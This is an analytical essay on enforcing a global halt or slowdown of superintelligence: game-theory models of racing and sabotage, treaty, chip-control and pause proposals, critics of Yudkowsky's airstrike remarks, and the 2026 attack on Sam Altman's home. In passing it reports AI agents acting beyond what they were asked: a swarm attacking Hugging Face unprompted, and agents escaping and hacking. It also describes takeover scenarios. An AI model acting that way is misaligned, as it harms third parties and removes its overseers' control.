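The catastrophe, *D*, appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a state compares the two. However large *D* is, the state deploys whenever the prize, *V*, is more than *I*/π. If *I* is 1, π is one half and *D* is 100, it deploys once the prize exceeds 2, though it should expect a net loss unless the prize exceeds 102. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back survives, so the catastrophe does not cancel, and with the same numbers the state would hold back until the prize reached 102.

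Suppose we add sabotage to this model, ignoring the cost of escalation, and a state that holds back can stop its rival's system nine times out of ten. Sabotage then reduces the harm that state expects by 45 units. The size of the catastrophe did nothing to discourage racing, but it now gives the state a strong reason to sabotage. The prize needed to make racing worthwhile also rises from 2 to 20. This supports MAIM's prediction that states will want to sabotage one another, and gives weaker support to the hope that they will stop racing.

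In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful result. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, each state either pauses, which is safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both governments think losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with losing the race, each has a selfish reason to pause. If they fear it less, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other, or the state that is behind may race while the leader pauses. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. A credible threat of sabotage might help most when both states want a joint pause and lack only trust, because a state that paused could still sabotage a rival that cheated.

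*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, though the economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster begins when AI capabilities get ahead of it. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its newest capabilities for a time, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. This supports both Arnold's worry about visibility and the inspections that MAIM's proponents recommend.

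The disagreement comes largely from timing. Tan looks at the last decision in a race, when each state assumes that if it does not deploy, its rival will. In the other two models, a state has some reason to think its restraint could last. Deterrence therefore has a better chance if it starts well before anyone is ready to deploy, but that is when governments have the least evidence that they need it.

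### Whether to encourage it

People who accept MAIM's prediction could still disagree about whether governments should want it. Delaney compares three outcomes: sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a long joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States builds superintelligence alone. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who expects alignment to be easy, or who thinks a nuclear war would ruin the long-term future, would not. People also disagree about how bad it would be to share the future with China.

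Governments and companies are now deciding how to build and secure data centres, and supporters and opponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have them choose differently. Supporters would put data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a frightened rival could see what was happening inside and would not need missiles. Opponents would fortify the data centres and spread training across several sites. Delaney thinks both sides should pay for research on verification, since a government that can check what its rival is doing has less reason to attack on a guess.

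## Advocates who seek a halt or a slowdown by civil means

Most people who campaign against superintelligence ask for a treaty, a law or a slower pace of development, not for anyone to bomb or sabotage a data centre. They mostly propose inspections, limits on chip sales and economic sanctions to deal with a country that refuses, though many never discuss that case. But few of them explicitly rule out force, and ControlAI leaves room for it.

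### Proposals that name no penalty

PauseAI (2024) wants every UN member to sign a treaty that stops the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee that the systems are safe. An agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites would approve large training runs and new releases. The treaty would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, and any model expected to outperform GPT-4, however little computing it took. Inspectors could track chips, monitor energy use, visit data centres and chip factories, and reward whistleblowers.

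PauseAI's proposal has no penalty for a country that stays out or cheats, though the group does not assume that everyone will cooperate. It wants a global treaty because it doubts that any country would give up a competitive advantage for long while others kept theirs. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, writes in *Pause World* that even a treaty between only the United States and China would be an improvement and a base for a wider one. PauseAI condemned the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's house and tells its members to protest peacefully, but these rules for campaigners do not settle what governments may do.

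Other treaty proposals also concentrate on detection. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose that governments test emergency plans for quickly halting dangerous AI development. According to their summary of the treaty's enforcement article, members would promise to develop the infrastructure to enforce the treaty, which postpones the question of penalties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which auditors could pause a project if they found its risks unacceptable.

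The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which proposes prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement is about thirty words long and does not mention enforcement, which probably made it easier for people with such different politics to sign. Signing it does not show what a person thinks about force. MIRI cites the statement alongside a draft treaty that permits strikes.

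Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody could know whether a country was developing AI in secret. He put his hopes in cooperation among scientists. In 2024 he and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science*, with other researchers. It calls for governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development if dangerous abilities appear. These are powers over companies, and the article does not propose attacking another country's data centres.

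### Control of chips and trade

Countries that join a ban can enforce it to some extent without military threats if they control the hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who include PauseAI's founder Joep Meindertsma, propose a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would license large users of computing power, register who owns the chips, and restrict exports. A country that refused to take part would find it hard to buy chips.

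Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes building some of the controls into the chips. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), he calls for legal limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. The training limit is a thousand times MIRI's, and the running limit is about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Chips would report their location and need regular permission to keep working. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. If a country broke the rules, whoever issued the permissions could disable its chips by not renewing them, without an attack. This would not work on chips the country had made itself.

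In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on building data centres. His reasons included jobs and the power of wealthy technology companies as well as safety. A moratorium is easy to enforce at home, since builders need permits and electricity, but companies could build abroad. Some supporters, after consulting Yudkowsky, added a ban on GPU exports meant to prevent that.

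### ControlAI's case against a data-centre ban

ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence everywhere but opposes an American ban on data centres. Leahy and Alfour argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that companies would put the money into better algorithms instead. They cite an estimate that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, originally cost about $43,000, and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73. They also argue that companies could use existing data centres or move the work overseas, and that Chinese companies would carry on.

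In their other argument, they distinguish superintelligence from its precursors, such as chips and current AI systems. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because nobody could control it. But precursors are useful to armies, scientists and businesses, so a country that gave them up alone would be disarming unilaterally. They therefore want agreements on precursors to take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined.

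This protects the first countries to sign, but it can delay a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

Leahy and Alfour are unusually specific about what should happen to countries that do not comply:

- Countries that build data centres above a certain size could face export controls.
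- Countries that automate too much of their economy, or let general-purpose AI into military command, could face sanctions, tariffs or trade embargoes.
- Other countries would have "a legitimate right to self-defense" against a country that pursues superintelligence.

The second would cover much more than superintelligence projects. Many rich countries are automating office work as fast as they can, and Leahy and Alfour do not specify how much automation is too much. The third is the same legal idea that MIRI uses to justify its Protective Actions. Leahy and Alfour do not mention airstrikes, and self-defence could begin with a cyberattack, but their position is not purely civil.

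### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By then, Anthropic's AI system Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

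The signatories of the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* want the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but they do not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By mid-September, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think the tools are essential because companies and countries do not trust one another, but warn that the science of verification is still young. The industry would also have to agree on what a slowdown would limit, which could be models' capabilities, the computing power that companies use for research, or the share of their resources that goes into new systems.

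Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He did not want to halt progress, and he proposed three steps:

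1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

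Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, makes several criticisms in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), including that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei partly answers this in his November essay by proposing legislation.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. These laws would let governments block risky training and might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei would also let American states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even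 if they followed the rules.

Amodei relies on trade controls in dealing with China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his September essay asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's government rejected the plan. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two", but Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up. He therefore needs either a bigger lead or China's agreement. Chip controls may extend the lead, but they may also make China less likely to agree.

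In his November essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". In December he said he would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). But he doubted that such an agreement would last, and preferred to combine regulation with chip controls and limits on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026).

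Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib would put more pressure on China to make a deal. They think China will never accept permanent second place, so they argue that the United States should offer mutual limits and threaten to throttle trade if China refuses (Salib, 2026, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*).

### How the proposals treat a country that refuses

| Proposal | Pressure on a country that refuses | Military force |
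|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | None named | Not mentioned |
| October 2025 statement | None named | Not mentioned |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None named | Not mentioned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Export controls on chips | Not part of the plan |
| Aguirre | Limits built into chips | Not part of the plan |
| Data-centre moratorium | Ban on GPU exports to countries without similar rules | Not part of the plan |
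| Amodei | Chip controls, which he wants for China in any case | Not part of the plan |
| Goldstein and Salib | Restrictions on trade | Not part of the plan |
| Leahy and Alfour | Export controls, sanctions and embargoes | Possible, as self-defence |

Most of the movement has not asked for airstrikes, so critics are wrong to attribute that demand to all of it. But few, if any, of the proposals reject military force outright, and the movement's members have not promised to oppose airstrikes.

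### The case for relying on civil measures

The best argument for the civil approach is that force would help in very few cases. The United States and China are the most likely to build superintelligence, and an attack on either could start a nuclear war. Most other countries would need imported chips, so an embargo might stop them. Force would therefore help only against countries that could build superintelligence despite an embargo but are weak enough to attack. There may be one or two, such as a nuclear-armed state with a large store of smuggled chips. A supporter of civil measures can reasonably think that so few cases don't justify organising a treaty around airstrikes.

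Arms control without automatic military enforcement has also worked better than its critics sometimes admit. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, yet between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The American government estimated that this lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The agreement began to collapse after the United States left it in 2018. American and Israeli leaders had kept open the threat of military action throughout the negotiations, so the agreement is not a pure example of civil pressure.

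Governments can also stop their own companies without violence. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that US government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. This shows only that a government can take a finished model out of use. Still, American companies lead the field, so a law that bound them would cover much of the immediate danger.

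### The objection from a determined state

Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. If MIRI is right, a ban on superintelligence must hold without any such exception.

Chips are harder to make than bombs in some respects, but an embargo does not remove the ones a country already has. Suppose a tenth of its chips fail each year, while better algorithms double what the remaining ones can achieve. After five years, its effective computing power would have grown by a factor of

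$$(0.9 \times 2)^{5} \approx 19$$

These rates are only illustrative. If algorithms improved by 10% a year, the embargo would hold the country roughly level. The civil approach therefore depends heavily on slowing research as well as hardware. PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and, if necessary, the development of better chips. An isolated country would then lose access to other people's discoveries but could still make its own.

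Another reply is that delay has value even if the ban eventually fails. Amodei dismisses the 2023 proposal for a pause because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he calls today's models an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, an embargo that held a rival back for two years could give researchers enough time to make AI much safer. Yudkowsky expects the work to take decades, so on his view two years would achieve little. This difference causes much of the disagreement about force, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on how well embargoes work.

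Courts might also enforce a ban. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) recommends studying the International Criminal Court, but warns against simply copying it. The court tries individuals, so a similar body could prosecute the people who ran a banned project without harming people nearby. But it has no police, and the United States, Russia and China are not members. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but Mongolia did not arrest him when he visited the next year, although its membership required it to. A court like this would be most useful against people who want to travel or do business abroad, which includes most AI executives but not the leaders of a state that has accepted isolation.

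Civil pressure can lead to war. In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Historians disagree about how far the embargo caused the attack, but Japan's leaders knew their oil was running out. A strict embargo on chips could put China in a similar position, and the most advanced chip factories are just across the strait in Taiwan. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage. Supporters of chip controls can reply that such an embargo leaves more time to negotiate than an airstrike does, and they are probably right, provided they offer China something it would accept.

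Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a different way to win over countries outside the American alliance. The proposal would start a United Nations process on verification and give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body that no single coalition controls. China might find this easier to accept than Amodei's plan, but a body that represented everyone could take years to agree on anything.

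In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues for preparing now because, without groundwork, governments may later be unable to coordinate or may have to do so by much worse means. Advocates who would accept force as one of those means have the same reasons as Yudkowsky to say so early. Those who would oppose force even if an embargo failed should acknowledge that they prefer the risk of a broken ban to the risk of a war.

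## How critics describe these positions

Public criticism of using force against AI projects has mostly concerned two sentences in Yudkowsky's *TIME* article. Within days, the technology news site Futurism said that a machine learning expert "calls for bombing data centers", a headline preserved in Lifeboat Foundation's *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers* (2023). Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the people he considers AI doomers were "already calling for physical violence".

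The 2025 book drew further criticism. *New Scientist*'s reviewer wrote that, under the proposals, nations would have to be ready to enforce the limits on chips by "bombing unregistered data centres, even if this risks nuclear war". Ball wrote in *The end is nigh* (*The Spectator*, 2025) that nuclear powers would track all AI research and attack any country that engaged in it.

| Description | What Yudkowsky wrote | Accuracy |
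|---|---|---|
| He called for bombing data centres (Futurism) | States should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a ban | Partly accurate, because the conditions are missing |
| He wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons (Vice) | Allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange; he later specified conventional strikes | False, though the article's wording left room for the mistake |
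| He prefers nuclear war to advanced AI (Vice's headline) | Preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange | Partly accurate |
| Advocates call for violence (Andreessen) | States may have to use force; private individuals should not | Partly accurate |
| The book would bomb unregistered data centres at the risk of nuclear war (*New Scientist*) | If diplomacy fails, allies should use cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrikes, even under nuclear threat | Accurate, but omits the milder steps |
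| The book would attack any country that does AI research (Ball) | The target is a data centre that defies the limits | Partly accurate, because it makes the target far too broad |

Ball also mocks the book for assuming that the great powers would trust one another to keep their commitments. But Yudkowsky and Soares want observers from several countries to monitor the chips because they do not expect governments to rely on trust.

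### The dispute over "bombing"

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky accuses some accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, of fabricating quotations. He never used the words "bombing datacenters" or "nuking datacenters". He thinks his actual phrase, about destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", clearly describes, even out of context, states protecting a ban that already works elsewhere, not "some guy with a truck bomb" who attacks one data centre while all the others keep running. He writes that when he objects, his critics answer that he "pretty much said that" and that the difference is unimportant. He replies that the change must be important if they think it is worth lying about.

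Critics are right that an airstrike is a bombing, but the word misleads when a writer leaves out Yudkowsky's conditions. A profile in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, uses it fairly. Its author disagrees with Yudkowsky that "we should bomb data centres if rogue nations" threaten to build superhuman AI in violation of international agreements. A later Futurism article mentioned only that Yudkowsky had "previously called for bombing machine learning data centers", and a reader could easily conclude that he wanted to bomb existing ones, such as Microsoft's and Google's. Lack of space is a poor excuse for the omission, since the trade publication Data Center Dynamics fitted his phrase into the headline *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*.

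Yudkowsky's reply works well against people who put invented words in quotation marks, but less well against an editor who carelessly shortens a sentence. Futurism quoted the airstrike passage correctly further down in its first article, but also wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", which was the site's own phrase.

### The nuclear descriptions

Vice also printed the passage it was criticising, so readers could check the headline against it. The headline has some basis, because Yudkowsky did rank a nuclear war above the alternative, but the alternative he had in mind was the death of everyone on Earth. Most readers in 2023 would have understood "advanced AI" as a better chatbot. Readers who expect humanity to survive advanced AI will find the headline's version monstrous, and they may never learn that Yudkowsky was assuming it would kill everyone.

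In *AI doomers will doom us*, the software engineer Vivek Haldar similarly compresses the view to "better to provoke nuclear war than get to AGI". "Provoke" is at least closer to Yudkowsky's position than "threaten to nuke", since in his scenario the other country would fire first.

Vice named the United States and China as the countries most likely to bomb each other's data centres under Yudkowsky's plan. Yudkowsky wanted both countries inside the agreement, so the bombing scenario is what might happen if the plan failed at its first step. That is a reasonable worry, but Vice presented it as the plan. Vice's claim that Yudkowsky's measures would "inevitably cause a wider war" is also a prediction about the policy, and he disputes it.

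### Whether he advocated violence

Yudkowsky admits that laws and treaties rest on force, but he denies that supporting them amounts to advocating violence. In his 2026 essay he argues that most people use "violence" to mean force that they cannot predict or avoid and that might come from anyone, which excludes taxes and treaties. In 2023 he gave the example of someone who shoots a city councillor for enforcing bad building rules. Even if the rules are wrong and ultimately rest on force, he argued, the gunman misuses language if he calls the councillor violent.

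Some readers doubted that state force is as avoidable as the essay suggests. One who lives in Russia replied that the authorities there write laws so that everyone breaks them and officials can punish whomever they choose. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to well-functioning states, but his treaty would also have to work in states that function badly.

Another objection applies more directly to airstrikes. A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the copy of the *TIME* article on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that arguing over the word "violence" missed the point, because Yudkowsky was proposing "an unprecedented sanctioning of force" against countries that had signed nothing. This is a better criticism than Andreessen's, because a holdout country would never have accepted the ban, whereas taxpayers live under the government that taxes them. Critics could accurately write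 that Yudkowsky would accept war in some circumstances, which most readers would already find alarming.

### Accelerationists and investors

Andreessen's essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, compares the AI debate to the American prohibition of alcohol, which Baptists campaigned for out of conviction and which made bootleggers rich. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes his conclusion that the bootleggers usually win, through "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel". On this view, people who sincerely fear extinction help large AI companies shut out smaller rivals.

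The objection that regulation would benefit large companies is a serious one against licensing rules that only they can afford to follow. It is weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, which would forbid the largest companies from training new models as big as those they already sell, so it is hard to see which of them would profit.

Andreessen also asks what testable hypothesis the doomers have, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were entering a danger zone. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can calculate where the dangerous thresholds are, but concludes that governments should therefore stop well short of them. Andreessen's conclusion is that such a theory is not science and cannot justify drastic restrictions, let alone force.

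The accelerationists' other argument is about what a ban would cost. John K. Clark, who replied to Yudkowsky's essay, wrote that without AI everyone reading it will be dead within a century, most of them much sooner, and that "with AI maybe not". Yudkowsky thinks a halt might have to last thirty years. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the delay would cost

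$$30 \times 60\ \text{million} \times 0.1 = 180\ \text{million lives}$$

That is a little over 2% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the halt would do more good than harm if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about two percentage points. The one-tenth figure is invented, and a larger one would help Clark's side. Still, the calculation suggests that accelerationists need the risk to be low as well as the benefits to be large, and according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), they believe it is low. The same article reports that Andreessen called the other side "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" on the day of the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's house.

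Haldar argues from a libertarian position that enforcing a moratorium would require a global authority able to look inside every data centre, and that this would subject companies and citizens to an "all-seeing police state". His claim about a global authority fairly describes MIRI's draft, but the claim about a police state fits it poorly, since people with ordinary computers would fall below the draft's limit on chips. That claim fits Bostrom's imagined "High-tech Panopticon" much better.

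### Émile Torres and the charge of a dangerous ideology

The philosopher Émile Torres criticises both the people who fear superintelligence and the people building it, for the same reason. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the name TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres says these movements share the hope that technology will remake human beings and carry their descendants into space. Torres once believed that superintelligence was inevitable and worked as a research assistant for the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

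Torres thinks this ideology is dangerous because it makes present lives count for so little. Bostrom gave an example of the reasoning in a 2013 paper. If the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ human lives, then lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point has an expected value of

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}\ \text{lives}$$

Someone who accepted this without any other moral limit could let a hundred million people die to reduce the risk by an amount too small to measure. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres warns that some believers now call for policies that could raise the risk of nuclear wars killing billions, and cites the *TIME* article as an example. Haldar similarly accuses them of "guilt-laundering" into a vast future.

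Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that Torres's case depends mainly on these movements' fondness for wild thought experiments, and that there is nothing sinister about atheists who look for meaning in improving the world. Yudkowsky's article also does not depend on the calculation. He wrote about the death of everyone now alive, including his own daughter, and a reader who does not care about distant generations could agree with him if the risk were high enough. Torres has a stronger point about the nuclear comparison. If a nuclear war killed five billion of the eight billion people now alive, extinction would kill three billion more, so anyone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse must be counting people who do not exist yet.

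*Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Torres, 2025) also lists Yudkowsky's failed forecasts. In 1996 he expected the singularity, when computers become more intelligent than humanity, to come in 2021, and he once predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. These mistakes are a good reason not to let one person's confidence decide when a government should attack, though they don't refute his present argument.

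Torres (2026) opposes leaving AI companies alone. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* calls the AI race "out-of-control" and describes plans for an institute that would warn newly elected members of Congress about the ideologies behind the race.

### Critics who reject the extinction premise

Many critics do not consider the question of enforcement because they do not believe that AI will kill everyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker has been the most prominent of them in 2026. In September, Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such contests reward quick put-downs. He accepted that AI has real dangers but called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips.

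Two months later, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) discussed *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker has argued since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not bring a desire to dominate. MIRI's argument about obstacles does not depend on such a desire.

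The AI company Mechanize wrote a more detailed rebuttal, which the commentator S.K. reposted with replies. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, since developers trained it to sound friendly. Mechanize answers that one could equally suspect a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. It argues that the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot, and that a theory that can explain both good and bad behaviour predicts neither. Mechanize also doubts that developers will get only one chance. It expects AI systems to pass through a middle stage in which engineers can find and correct problems, and compares systems at that stage to Microsoft, which is too powerful to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world.

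S.K. replies that no existing AI system could take over or survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. This is a sensible explanation, but it also means that the lack of attempts cannot count against the theory, which was Mechanize's complaint. The escapes and hacking by AI agents in 2026 are better evidence, though each side can use them. The systems did serious harm that nobody requested, as MIRI would expect, but the incidents also warned developers while the systems were still too weak to threaten humanity, as Mechanize would expect.

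Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* asks for extraordinary evidence but finds "a daisy chain of thought experiments". *New Scientist*'s reviewer compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. The comparison would be fair if the estimated risk were tiny, but the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put it at 5%, and people buy insurance against much less likely disasters. So a critic who uses the comparison has to show that the researchers' estimates are far too high.

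Several of these critics want more regulation and think talk of extinction hinders it. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* notes that *New Scientist* would rather people worked on problems such as climate change. Vice pointed to innocent Black people whom police had jailed because of facial recognition, and to nuclear weapons, which already exist. Speakers on a May 2026 episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 were frustrated that the main speaker at an event spent most of his time on doom and mentioned jobs and data centres only in passing.

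In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) makes the same complaint through satire, imagining a government that ignores its aviation engineers and pays bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Drones became safer through experts' slow, boring work on likely accidents, and Greenwood wants the same for AI. Critics like these would see an airstrike on a data centre as a war over a danger that doesn't exist.

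### Advocates who object to the proposal

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who also fear extinction from AI. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier declines to welcome the 2025 book merely because it makes more people worry about AI. "Details matter", she writes, because slightly different accounts of how AI takes over imply different research and policies. She calls the chip monitoring the book proposes "draconian". A limit of eight chips, backed by military force, makes most sense if a small hidden project could suddenly produce an unstoppable AI. An advocate who expects a slower takeover, with many AI systems and many warnings, has less reason to accept the limit or the use of force.

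Others object to Yudkowsky's tone. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* describes a split between MIRI and "incrementalists", who prefer cautious language to keep the trust of universities, companies and governments. Each camp believes what it says and thinks its own style persuades more people.

The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who called the policy unprecedented thought Israel had been right to bomb the Osirak reactor, a raid no treaty had authorised. The reader argued that governments had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons more than many experts expected, without an agreement to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor. Yudkowsky wants the threat announced in advance so that no country misjudges it, but the reader feared that announcing it would itself be "very incendiary" and preferred that states use force occasionally without ever promising to.

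## Whether fear of extinction leads to individual violence

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters the same day. Nobody was hurt. In 2023 Marc Andreessen had accused AI doomers of calling for physical violence, and people who agreed with him could now point to an apparent example.

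### The attack and the criminal case

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that Moreno-Gama came from Texas to kill the head of an AI company. Prosecutors allege that after the firebombing he hit the glass doors of the company's offices with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police say he was carrying a document containing a call to kill AI executives and investors, an admission of an attempt on the chief executive's life, and an appeal for others to join him. ABC News reported that court filings also describe writings that warned of "impending extinction". If he wrote these things, his stated motive was the danger that extinction-risk advocates warn about.

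His lawyers say he had a mental health crisis. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems.

The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, one involving a security guard at the house, and carry a sentence of 19 years to life, according to ABC News (2026). On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported. He also faces federal charges, one of which carries at least five years in prison. As of July he had not stood trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August. The court also heard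 that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but his lawyers were not seeking it at that point. Ward said the defendant had acute psychosis at the time of the attack.

His known link to the organised movement is slight. PauseAI said he had no role in the group but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that none explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". He may also have had help. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had asked his hotel for a late checkout two days before the attack.

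A second incident, on 12 April, is not evidence about the effects of believing in extinction. San Francisco police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun from a car in Sam Altman's neighbourhood. The department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) gives no motive and does not mention Altman. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone was targeting his home. Some coverage still treated it and the earlier Molotov attack as a series. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) called both "attacks".

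### The argument that the belief incites violence

White House adviser Sriram Krishnan and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, are among those who argue that belief in near-certain extinction implies or incites violence. These two charges need different evidence.

The argument that belief in AI extinction risk logically implies violence starts with murder. Most people think it is right to use force against someone who is about to commit it. If the heads of a few companies are about to kill everyone on Earth, force against them seems justified too. A critic can then conclude that advocates who stay peaceful either do not really believe what they say or have not yet faced its implications.

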